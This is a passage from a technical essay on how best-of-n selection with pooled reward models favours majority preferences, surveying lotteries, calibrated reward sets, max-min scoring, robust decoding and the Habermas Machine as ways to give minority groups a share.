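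Much of the fair-ranking literature ties exposure to merit. Measuring an answer's merit by its reward score, the obvious choice for best-of-n, makes the test circular. The pooled score favours the majority's answer, so that answer appears to deserve selection every time. Under the principle of Diaz and colleagues, for example, an answer with a higher relevance grade should always come first. If the grades came from the pooled reward model, best-of-n would meet this target perfectly.

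The job-applicant example has the same weakness, because an applicant's relevance is the share of employers who consider them relevant, which is already a pooled judgement. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small advantage could come from 3 per cent of employers being biased against women, but they leave that problem aside.

*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) argues that researchers adopted relevance as a measure of worthiness mainly because it was convenient. Balagopalan and her coauthors ask who an item is supposed to be valuable to, since a job seeker and an employer can benefit from different rankings. They want researchers to make clear whose judgement a score represents. They propose five criteria that a score should meet before anyone uses it to allocate exposure. One is comparability, which means that scores should support accurate proportional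 comparisons.

Bradley–Terry scores fail this test. In the worked example, the blunt answer scores 0.85 points more than the tactful one. If the scores are 0.85 and 0, exposure in proportion to merit gives the blunt answer every selection. Adding 1 to both scores changes none of the reward model's predictions, but the blunt answer's share falls to 65 per cent. Adding 10 instead reduces it to 52 per cent. Exposure in proportion to the reward score is therefore not well defined.

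Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, offer a way to avoid treating the score as merit. They regard scores, ratings and grades only as evidence about merit, which nobody observes directly. The system should use the evidence to work out how probable different levels of merit are, and then give each item a chance of a high place that reflects the probability that it deserves one. When only first place counts, their condition is

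$$P(\text{item } x \text{ is selected}) \;\ge\; \phi \cdot P(\text{item } x \text{ has the highest merit})$$

where φ, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the requirement is. At φ = 1, an item with a 30 per cent chance of being the best has to win exactly 30 per cent of the time. Only the order of the merits matters, so the condition doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point.

Whether this helps a minority depends on the definition of merit. Suppose merit means being the answer that most people prefer, and we start with no opinion about how people are split. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, there is still an 11 per cent chance that most people prefer B, so at φ = 1, B should win 11 per cent of selections. If A wins 70 of 100, the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000. B still wins 30 per cent of comparisons, but the extra data has removed nearly all the uncertainty about which group is bigger. Under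 this definition, the condition gives B a substantial share of selections only when there is too little evidence to tell which answer most people prefer, so it does little for a well-documented minority.

Singh and colleagues defined a film's merit in their ratings experiment as its average rating across all users, but they point out that a personalised system could use each user's own rating instead. If merit means being the answer the person asking prefers, and the system knows nothing about that person, B has a 30 per cent chance of being the best. At φ = 1, this gives the 28–12 target for the contested prompts, and more data about the population doesn't eliminate the minority's share.

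Singh and colleagues accept that this only moves the ethical question into the definition of merit, but argue that it belongs there, because people can examine and dispute an explicit assumption more easily than one hidden in an algorithm. For a pooled reward model, making the assumption explicit would mean stating whether merit refers to the majority's preference or the individual user's.

A model can also be more uncertain about one group than another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) describes a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. Of the 10,000 majority applicants, a model gives 1,000 a 90 per cent chance of being qualified and the rest a 1 per cent chance. It has less information about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives them all a 10 per cent chance. About 200 of them are qualified, but if the college admitted applicants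 in order of these probabilities, all 500 places would go to majority applicants. A lottery among all qualified applicants would admit about 84 from the minority.

The model's estimates in this example are correct on average for both groups, so the problem is not ordinary bias. A reward model trained on few comparisons from a minority could have the same problem. It might give similar, middling scores to all the answers in the minority's preferred style because it can't distinguish the excellent ones, and best-of-n would then pass over even those. Rastogi and Joachims propose selecting an equal fraction of the relevant candidates from each group. In their experiments, neither exposure constraints nor the method of Singh and colleagues typically achieved this when the model was much less certain about one group than the other. Their proposal relies on a person to review the selected candidates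 and identify the qualified ones, whereas best-of-n usually sends its choice straight to the user.

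## Sharing selections between groups by randomising

Best-of-n gives the majority every contested selection because it always takes the highest score. A lottery gives the other candidates some chance of winning too. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a simple version. The system draws n candidates as usual, then selects candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

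where $r_i$ is its score. This formula is called a softmax, and λ is the temperature. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, all the candidates have the same chance, which amounts to no selection at all.

In the example about the colleague, the scores were 2.1, 1.9, 1.2 and −0.3. At λ = 1, the selected response would tell the user to confront the colleague 43 per cent of the time, to have a quiet word with the manager 35 per cent, and to keep a record 18 per cent. The vague paragraph would be selected the other 4 per cent of the time.

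Plackett–Luce sampling extends the same lottery to a whole ranking. It draws first place with these probabilities, removes the winner, draws second place from the rest, and so on. Best-of-n needs only first place. A developer can implement the lottery by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each $r_i/\lambda$ and taking the highest total.

### Temperature and the base model's mix

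In the worked example, 70 per cent of annotators prefer blunt answers (A), 30 per cent prefer tactful ones (B), and A scores ln(0.7/0.3) higher. If the candidate set contains equal numbers of each, then at λ = 1

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.7/0.3} = 0.3$$

The lottery reproduces the annotators' split because the Bradley–Terry model is itself a softmax over two scores. When the base model writes each type half the time, the numbers of A and B candidates vary by chance, and the lottery selects B 35 per cent of the time at n = 4 and 31 per cent at n = 16. Ordinary best-of-n would select B 6.25 per cent and 0.0015 per cent of the time, respectively.

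The match depends on both the temperature and the base model. If the base model writes B with probability $q$ and n is large, B's share is

$$P(B) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(7/3)^{1/\lambda}}$$

| Temperature | Base model writes B 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 16% | 62% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 30% | 79% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 40% | 85% |
| Very large | 10% | 50% | 90% |

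If the base model rarely writes the type of response the minority prefers, neither changing the temperature nor enlarging the candidate set can raise that type's share of selections above the base model's own rate. Dividing each candidate's weight by how often the base model writes its type would restore the 30 per cent, but the system would then have to identify each candidate's type.

A higher temperature also makes bad answers more likely to be selected. The vague paragraph about communication is selected 0.4 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5 and 4 per cent at λ = 1, although perhaps nobody wants it. The softmax gives answers with the same score the same probability, even if a minority loves one and everybody mildly dislikes the other.

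The problem is worse with real scores, because the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A lottery weighted by those scores would return the lower-scoring of two answers about a fifth of the time in both cases.

### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trained only to maximise the reward always gives the answer the majority prefers, however narrow the majority. They call a model *preference matching* if its answers follow the softmax of the reward scores at λ = 1, with no influence from the base model.

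Ordinary training doesn't achieve this, even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty ties the trained model to the base model. With the standard strength of penalty in their analysis, the ideal result for two answers is

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y_1) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y_1)\,p_{\text{reward}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_1)\,p_{\text{reward}}(y_1) + p_{\text{base}}(y_2)\,p_{\text{reward}}(y_2)}$$

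Soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution as n grows, which is why the base model's mix of answers affected the results in the table. If the base model gives one of the answers almost no probability, the trained model does too, whatever the annotators preferred. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*.

To see how common the conditions for collapse are, they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B. The base model usually gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's predictions were much more spread out. Differences in length may partly explain this, because every extra word makes an exact text less probable. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the problem for users, who care how often they get a tactful answer, not one particular wording.

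Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \log Z(x) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the softmax distribution and $Z(x)$ is the sum in its denominator. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model matches $\pi^*$ exactly. In practice, a small model trained this way wrote unnatural text, probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the bonus rewards variety among them too. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses that the base model considered reasonably likely.

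With that change, the average divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, the same as if a model always gave an answer that the reward model expected only 21 per cent of people to prefer. The new training also more than doubled the average length of Llama's answers.

### Tests with documents

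Two studies tested lotteries and quotas in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds documents and a language model reads a few of them before it answers. These systems rank documents rather than answers, and a language model that reads five documents can ignore a bad one. Best-of-n returns only the selected answer, so if that answer is bad, the user gets a bad answer.

Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, used Plackett–Luce sampling to choose five documents per request. They tested 12 systems on seven personalisation tasks and varied the amount of randomness. With a little randomness, answer quality matched or beat that of a fixed ranking for all 12 systems on a writing task and for eight on a classification task, although most of the differences could be due to chance. When the choice was close to uniformly random, quality fell for all 12 systems on both tasks,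 and 21 of the 24 drops were statistically significant. About 31 per cent of the documents in the writing task were useful, so even a random draw often included one. A lottery over chatbot answers should likewise reduce quality less when many of the candidates are good.

*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) compared four ways of choosing five Wikipedia biographies from 50 candidates. GPT-4o mini then used the chosen five to name leading figures in a field. Half of the 4,800 biographies in the dataset were of women.

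| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited biographies | People named with a correct citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 12.5% | 13% | 86.5% |
| Plackett–Luce lottery | 9.4% | 11% | 78% |
| Quota for women | 29% | 35% | 87.5% |
| Lottery that corrects exposure as it goes | 52% | 63% | 61% |

The plain lottery didn't help women, because their biographies had lower relevance scores and the lottery followed the scores. The quota aimed to give women about half of the places, but they got only 29 per cent of the exposure, probably in large part because they were placed low in the ranking. With the weights from the job-site example, two women in the last two of five places get 28 per cent of the exposure. In best-of-n, where only first place counts, they would get none.

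The correcting lottery raised women's chances whenever their share of exposure fell behind. Exposure became nearly equal, but quality fell a lot, which Tikoo attributes to less relevant biographies moving up the list. The experiment used only four question templates and one language model, so the size of the drop may differ in other systems.

### Drawing a reward model at random

A system can pick a set of preferences at random, rather than an answer, and then select the answer that ranks highest under them. The simplest version, which social choice theorists call a *random dictatorship*, picks one person at random and follows their choice. In the worked example, it picks a member of the minority 30 per cent of the time.

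Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, which is an advantage over the Borda count. They also consider a model that chooses between two answers at random, with the probabilities that a pooled reward model predicts. They prove that if it faces the same mix of questions as in training, everyone gets the same expected benefit as if the system had followed a randomly chosen annotator each time. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences depend linearly on the same features of the answers. Under that assumption, the minority loses its share because the system always takes the higher score, not because of the pooling of two-way comparisons itself.

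Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, offer a way to draw preferences without knowing who made which comparison. They learn a small set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every prompt and pair of answers,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

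The left side is the total weight of the reward functions that prefer $y_1$, and the right side is the share of annotators who do. In the worked example, two reward functions are enough, one with a weight of 0.7 that prefers A and one with a weight of 0.3 that prefers B.

For each request, the system can pick a reward function at random, with probabilities set by the weights, and run ordinary best-of-n with it. The outcome depends much less on the base model's mix than it does under soft best-of-n. If the base model writes B 10 per cent of the time, B wins 24 per cent of selections at n = 16 and 30 per cent at n = 64, compared with less than 5 per cent under the softmax. The vague paragraph would win only if one of the functions ranked it first.

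The number of reward functions needed doesn't grow with the number of annotators. If developers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair that splits $p$ to $1-p$ would be

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

so 25 functions would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true split. Developers don't have those preferences, however, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard. They therefore train the functions one at a time, fitting each to the error that the earlier ones left and then readjusting all the weights.

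They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In many cases, two to four functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the best possible single reward that always sides with the majority. That benchmark is easy to beat, because on a 70–30 split such a reward has a squared error of 0.09, while a softmax over two correctly spaced scores would have none. The functions also ranked answers quite differently from one another. This could mean they captured distinct viewpoints, but training noise would also make their rankings differ.

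A more serious limitation for best-of-n is that calibration covers only pairs of answers. As the earlier example with three answers showed, populations with different favourites can produce the same pairwise splits, so a perfectly calibrated set might never select the answer that half the population likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't rule this out, and suggest asking people to choose the best of several answers.

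### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues, whose standard compares a group's share of selections with its share of the population, also provide an algorithm for meeting it. For each answer, they find its worst result against any other answer:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} p(y_i \succ y_j)$$

The people who like an answer best prefer it to every alternative, so their share of the population is at most $u_i$. The algorithm then selects each answer with probability $u_i / \sum_j u_j$.

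In the earlier four-answer example, A's worst result was 70 per cent, B's was 30 per cent, and the two weaker tactful answers each had a worst result of zero. The algorithm therefore selects A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, which exactly matches people's first choices. The match is always exact when all but two of the answers lose unanimously to some other answer.

In other cases, each group gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share. When half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every $u_i$ is 50 per cent, so each answer wins a third of the time. Each group gets two-thirds of its proportional share, and the rest goes to B, everyone's second choice. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based only on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share, which is also two-thirds here.

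The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films chosen by standard reward maximisation beat a randomly chosen film in 78 per cent of comparisons, but at least one group never got its favourite. The proportional algorithm's choices won 60 per cent and gave every group at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. An added softmax parameter let them move gradually between these two results.

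The benefit was less clear when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on simulated preferences about writing style and level of expertise. For style, the worst-served group got 0.50 of its proportional share, compared with 0.38 under DPO, and the win rate hardly changed. For expertise, the fraction rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited, and Kim and colleagues think its errors hid some of the effect.

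### Maximal lotteries favour a clear majority

Not every lottery shares selections with minorities. A *maximal lottery*, which appeared earlier as the rule with the best guarantee on average utility, is a set of probabilities π that no other set can beat on average. If $M_{ab}$ is the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a, it satisfies

$$\pi^{\top} M \pi' \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative lottery } \pi'$$

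In the worked example, a lottery that selects B with probability $s$ has an average margin of $s(0.3 - 0.7) = -0.4s$ against a system that always selects A. This margin is negative unless $s$ is zero, so the only maximal lottery always selects A. The same is true whenever one answer beats every other by a majority, even 51–49.

Maximal lotteries need to randomise only when no answer beats every other answer by majority. If one person ranks three colours red, blue, green, a second ranks them green, red, blue, and a third ranks them blue, green, red, each colour loses to another by two votes to one. The maximal lottery then gives each colour a one-third chance. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that training methods that look for such an equilibrium give probability only to answers in the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside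 it.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found this concentration in real votes. When they used Arena data to choose among language models, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then grouped voters by the language of their prompts and looked for the lottery that did best for the worst-served group. This robust lottery split its probability among four models. It raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones. In the two-group example, the fully robust version would give A and B half the selections each, whatever the groups' sizes. The robust method also requires knowing which group each comparison came from.

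### The case for always choosing the majority's answer

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some share of selections and always choose an answer that beats all the others. Developers therefore have to choose between the two, as in the example with 100 prompts, where the groups agree on 60 and disagree on 40, and the majority makes up 70 per cent of users.

| Rule for the contested prompts | Prompts on which the majority is satisfied | Prompts on which the minority is satisfied | Average |
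|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's answer | 100 | 60 | 88% |
| Proportional lottery | 88 | 72 | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 80 | 80 | 80% |

The proportional lottery gives each minority member 12 more satisfactory answers and each majority member 12 fewer, so average satisfaction falls by 4.8 percentage points.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that if a majority of people prefer one answer to all the others, a model should return it. They find it counterintuitive that the Borda count can select a different answer, and a poor reflection of what the group wants.

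The case against sharing selections is even stronger when the system doesn't know who is asking. If 700 of 1,000 requests on contested prompts come from the majority, a proportional lottery returns the minority's answer 300 times, but 210 of those answers go to members of the majority, and 210 of the minority's 300 requests get the majority's answer. In total, 420 requests get the other group's answer, compared with 300 if the system always chooses the majority's answer.

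Even people who didn't know which group they would belong to would have reason to reject the lottery, because it satisfies them 58 per cent of the time, while always following the majority satisfies them 70 per cent of the time. Similarly, someone betting on draws from an urn with 70 red balls and 30 blue ones should bet on red every time. Always following the majority can also treat people equally, in the sense that everyone's preference counts the same. A user who wants a more tactful answer can often ask for one.

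More generally, if a majority with share $m$ prefers one of two answers, the lottery reduces the share of satisfied users by

$$m - \big(m^2 + (1-m)^2\big) = (2m-1)(1-m)$$

This is 12 percentage points at 70–30, close to its maximum of 12.5 at 75–25, but only about one point at 51–49 or 99–1. The objection is therefore weak when opinion is almost evenly divided, which is also when best-of-n is most arbitrary.

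### Intensity and repeated loss

One reply is that counting satisfied users ignores how much they care. Suppose, as in the worked example, that majority members gain 0.1 from getting their preferred answer and minority members gain 1.0. The average value per user is then 0.07 for always choosing A, 0.14 for the proportional lottery, and 0.30 for always choosing B. A lottery's average value lies between those of the answers it mixes, so it can never beat the better one. How much users care is a reason to find out which answer matters more to them, and a lottery is at most a hedge for when developers can't find out.

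Randomising can also be a poor hedge. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average welfare. This happens when a small group cares intensely about something that most people weakly oppose, because the lottery still mostly follows the majority. They generally didn't find this pattern in four datasets of real choices, including Community Alignment, and the loss there was limited. But the lottery left some of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss between the answers would have.

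As an alternative, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. On Community Alignment, this protected the people who would otherwise have been harmed, but it lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from accommodating a few people's preferences. The method also requires an estimate of each person's preferences, which pooled comparisons don't provide.

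The reply from repeated loss is a more convincing argument for lotteries. People can accept losing a vote when they expect to win others, but in the example the same 30 per cent lose all 40 contested prompts. On this view, a minority member's first win on a contested prompt matters more than a majority member's fortieth. Over all the prompts, with the lottery, the majority's 70 users lose 840 satisfactory answers and the minority's 30 users gain 360. The lottery is worthwhile only if a minority gain counts at least 2.33 times as much as a majority loss. That weighting seems reasonable if the minority would otherwise always lose on matters it cares about, but not if the groups disagree only about minor matters such as bullet points.

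This reply depends on the same people losing each time. If a different 30 per cent lost on each contested prompt, everyone would be satisfied on about 88 prompts under a fixed winner, and the lottery would reduce that to about 83. In some populations the losers may mostly change from prompt to prompt, as they seemed to among the five human annotators in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Developers would need to know whether the same people keep losing before they could justify a lottery.

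### Inconsistent answers

A user who asks the same question twice might be told first to confront the colleague and then to speak privately to the manager. Language models already vary their answers, but a lottery makes the substance of the advice more likely to change, which could reduce people's trust in it.

Drawing once per user and keeping the result would make the advice consistent, but 70 per cent of the minority and 30 per cent of the majority would never get their preferred type of answer. Drawing once per conversation is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the advice stable while someone is discussing a problem and still lets the results even out over time. However, independent draws can produce long runs of losses. A minority member has about a 3 per cent chance of losing any given ten contested prompts in a row. A schedule based on past results could prevent such runs.

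In rejection sampling, the lottery would choose the training examples. A model trained on a 70–30 mix should then roughly reproduce that mix in its answers, without any selection when a user asks a question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result. Under their assumptions, a single model that randomises its answers can give each person the same expected benefit as a random dictatorship would, or come as close as developers want.

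Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing the user answers from several reward functions, or combining them into one. Showing several answers would often be better than a lottery for advice about a colleague, because the user could see the options and choose. It works less well when the answers differ only in tone or length, since few people want to read the same advice twice.

### Questions that a lottery should not decide

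Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 30 per cent of annotators prefer an answer with a false date because it is better written, a proportional lottery would give users the false date 30 per cent of the time. Fixed selection at least returns the right answer when most annotators recognise it.

Safety questions are harder, because people disagree about how to balance preventing harmful answers against avoiding needless refusals. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) gives the example of a strict chatbot that answers 0.2 per cent of risky prompts harmfully but refuses 12 per cent of harmless requests. For a lenient version, the corresponding rates are 1 and 2 per cent. Using each version half the time would produce rates of 0.6 and 7 per cent, which might be acceptable to people who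 would reject one version or the other. But a single demanding stakeholder can rule out every mixture, for example by insisting on at most 0.1 per cent harmful replies, which neither version achieves.

A separate draw for every request also gives people a reason to keep trying. If each draw has a 70 per cent chance of refusal, someone who submits a dangerous request ten times has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Resubmitting doesn't help if the system always refuses. For highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's split. But they warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that apparently neutral answers can be biased.

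A developer could first remove candidates that are false, dangerous or poor, and then hold a lottery among the rest. This would also keep the vague paragraph from being selected. But the filter is a fixed rule, and people disagree about what it should remove. A filter that uses a safety model trained on majority labels could remove every answer that a minority considers acceptable, or keep answers that a minority considers harmful.

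## Scoring each group or person separately before choosing

A lottery gives each group its favourite answer some of the time. A system that scores answers separately for each group can look for one answer that suits both. Suppose a majority of 70 per cent and a minority of 30 per cent score three candidates.

| Candidate | Majority's score | Minority's score | Mean weighted by group size | Lower score |
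|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.3 |

The weighted mean narrowly selects X, the minority's least favourite. Max-min selection compares only each response's lower group score, so it selects Y, which gives each majority member 0.2 less than X and each minority member 0.4 more. A pooled reward model fitted to consistent choices would select X, because 70 per cent of people prefer it to both alternatives.

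### What can go wrong with the lowest score

Max-min treats a score of 0.6 as equivalent in both groups, but Bradley–Terry training determines each group's scores only up to a constant. That constant is arbitrary, and changing it can make any of the three candidates win under max-min. If we add 0.6 to all the minority's scores, every weighted mean rises by 0.18 and X still has the highest. But the lower of each candidate's two scores becomes 0.8 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.3 for Z, so max-min now selects X too. If we instead subtract 0.4 from the minority's scores, max-min selects Z.

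*Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, points out the same problem and offers a fix. It adds a small penalty to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. If we similarly centre each group's scores on its average for the three candidates, Y wins whatever constants we started with. But zero then means "a typical answer", and one group may be much happier than another with typical answers. If all the candidates are secular, a religious user might find even the best of them unhelpful, and centred scores would hide this.

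The weighted mean has a related weakness, because it depends on how widely each group's scores are spread. Multiplying the minority's scores by 1.2 is enough to make Y win. Bradley–Terry scores are more spread out when people choose more consistently, so a group could gain influence because its members annotated carefully.

Scoring errors also do more damage under max-min than under the weighted mean. If the minority's reward model wrongly gives Y a score of 0.1, max-min switches to Z, the majority's least favourite, while the weighted mean still selects X. If every minority score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, max-min would fail to select Y about a quarter of the time. Small groups usually have the least reliable scores because they supply the fewest comparisons.

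Max-min also ignores group size. If the minority made up only 1 per cent of users, max-min would still select Y, so 99 people would each lose 0.2 for one person to gain 0.4. A small group could also get its favourite by exaggerating. If the minority claimed to value X and Y at zero, Z would win.

A compromise is to give low scores extra weight without looking only at the lowest. *DARC*, a 2026 method for reranking candidates when people disagree, uses an objective of this kind, called entropic. In its standard form, the objective is

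$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_g w_g\,e^{-\beta s_g(y)}$$

where $s_g$ is group g's score and $w_g$ is its share of the population. When β is close to zero, S is the weighted mean, and when β is very large, it is the lowest score. At β = 1, Y beats X by 0.67 to 0.63 in the original example, but X wins easily if the minority is only 1 per cent. This largely removes the veto of very small groups. It doesn't solve the problem of the arbitrary constant, since adding 0.6 to the minority's scores still makes X win.

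### Group-robust best-of-k and robust decoding

*Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min idea to best-of-n, which it calls best-of-k. The system draws k answers, scores each with several reward models, and aims to maximize the lowest score. The reward models represent criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, not groups of people as the title might suggest. Yoon and colleagues reason that developers often don't know how much a user or group cares about each criterion, so it is safer to avoid doing badly on any of them.

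Several of the same researchers extended the method in Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. Their system selects parts of an answer while writing it. At each step, the base model drafts several possible next blocks of text, and a separate predictor for each criterion estimates how well the finished answer would score. The system then finds the weights on the criteria that make the situation look worst, adds the block with the highest weighted total, and repeats. The underlying problem is

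$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\; \lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $V_g$ is the predicted score on criterion g, the weights $w_g$ add up to 1, and λ controls how far the output π may move from the base model. If a block is a whole answer, this becomes a robust form of best-of-n.

The block with the highest weighted total does not always have the highest minimum. In the X, Y, Z example, Y has the highest total with weights of 0.45 on the majority and 0.55 on the minority, but Z does with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

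Son and colleagues tested the method with a small Gemma model, using 16 drafts per step and blocks of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they took the lower of each answer's two scores and compared it with the lower score for the base model's answer. The table shows how often each method won, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
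|---|---|
| Robust decoding | 59.1% |
| Model trained to imitate robust decoding | 57.9% |
| Block-by-block selection with equal weights | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with equal weights | 54.6% |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% |

Robust decoding's lead over equal weights is only 1.5 percentage points. If GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The lead was larger, up to 20 per cent, when the reward models were the judges, but the method was designed to raise those scores. On another dataset with five criteria, equal weights made safety worse while improving the other four, whereas robust decoding improved safety. In a test with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, robust decoding stayed ahead of equal weights, though both did worse as the number of values grew.

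Finding the weights added less than 4.5 per cent to the time taken by block-by-block selection. But robust decoding took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 second for ordinary best-of-n with 16 candidates.

Protecting every criterion doesn't necessarily protect every group. A blunt answer and a tactful one could be equally helpful and harmless, in which case a minority's preference between them wouldn't affect the method's choice. Each criterion's reward model may also pool people's preferences, so a majority's idea of helpfulness can still decide the helpfulness score. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, does use groups of annotators, such as demographic groups or company teams, as did the *MaxMin-RLHF* experiments. However, both are training methods and don't select among finished candidates.

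### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, does not use a pooled score to make its selection. It helps a small group find common ground on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by its designers, describes how it works.

Each participant writes a short opinion, and a language model uses all the opinions to write a set of candidate group statements. A personalised reward model then uses each participant's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system converts these predictions into a ranking for each participant and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on comparing candidates in pairs. Because this method uses only rankings, adding 0.6 to all of one person's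 scores would not change the result.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each simulated election in the experiments had 16 candidates. Participants ranked the winners of four such elections, and the Schulze method again chose a winner. Participants then wrote critiques of that winner, which the system used to write and select a revised statement. A round took about 15 minutes.

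The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports that the research involved 5,700 participants in the UK. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. They repeated the study with a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, representative of the UK population. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which reuses the data, describes groups of four or five people and a set of nine questions.

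The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. The statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. The researchers measured this by converting the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and estimating how much each participant's opinion contributed to the winning statement. This method shows whose views the statement resembled, which may differ from who was satisfied with it.

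Minorities did surprisingly well, given that the Schulze method favours majorities. In the X, Y, Z example, it would select X, which 70 per cent of voters prefer to each alternative. The way the system writes its candidates probably protected minorities. The language model receives everyone's opinions, so each statement can already be a compromise, and dissenters get another chance to change the text through their critiques. Ordinary best-of-n has neither feature, so replacing its pooled score with a Schulze vote would not by itself help a minority.

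The candidate statements can still leave out an important position. In *Habermolt* (2026), a follow-up system, each person's AI agent can add a statement if it judges that a position is missing. All the agents then rank the statements, and the Schulze method again picks the winner.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A group may need to understand its disagreement more than it needs a statement everyone accepts. A simpler objection for most chatbot prompts is that users don't need a shared answer.

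### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues accept that minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's statements on average, but want that influence guaranteed in every vote. They use the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Roughly, it lets 30 per cent of people rule out the 30 per cent of answers they like least.

More exactly, let μ(S) be the chance that the language model writes an answer in the set S. A coalition T, out of N people, can block answer a if all its members prefer every answer in S to a, and

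$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{N} + \epsilon$$

The core contains every answer that no coalition can block. A small allowance, ε, makes blocking harder. The smallest ε at which no coalition can block an answer measures how far that answer is from the core.

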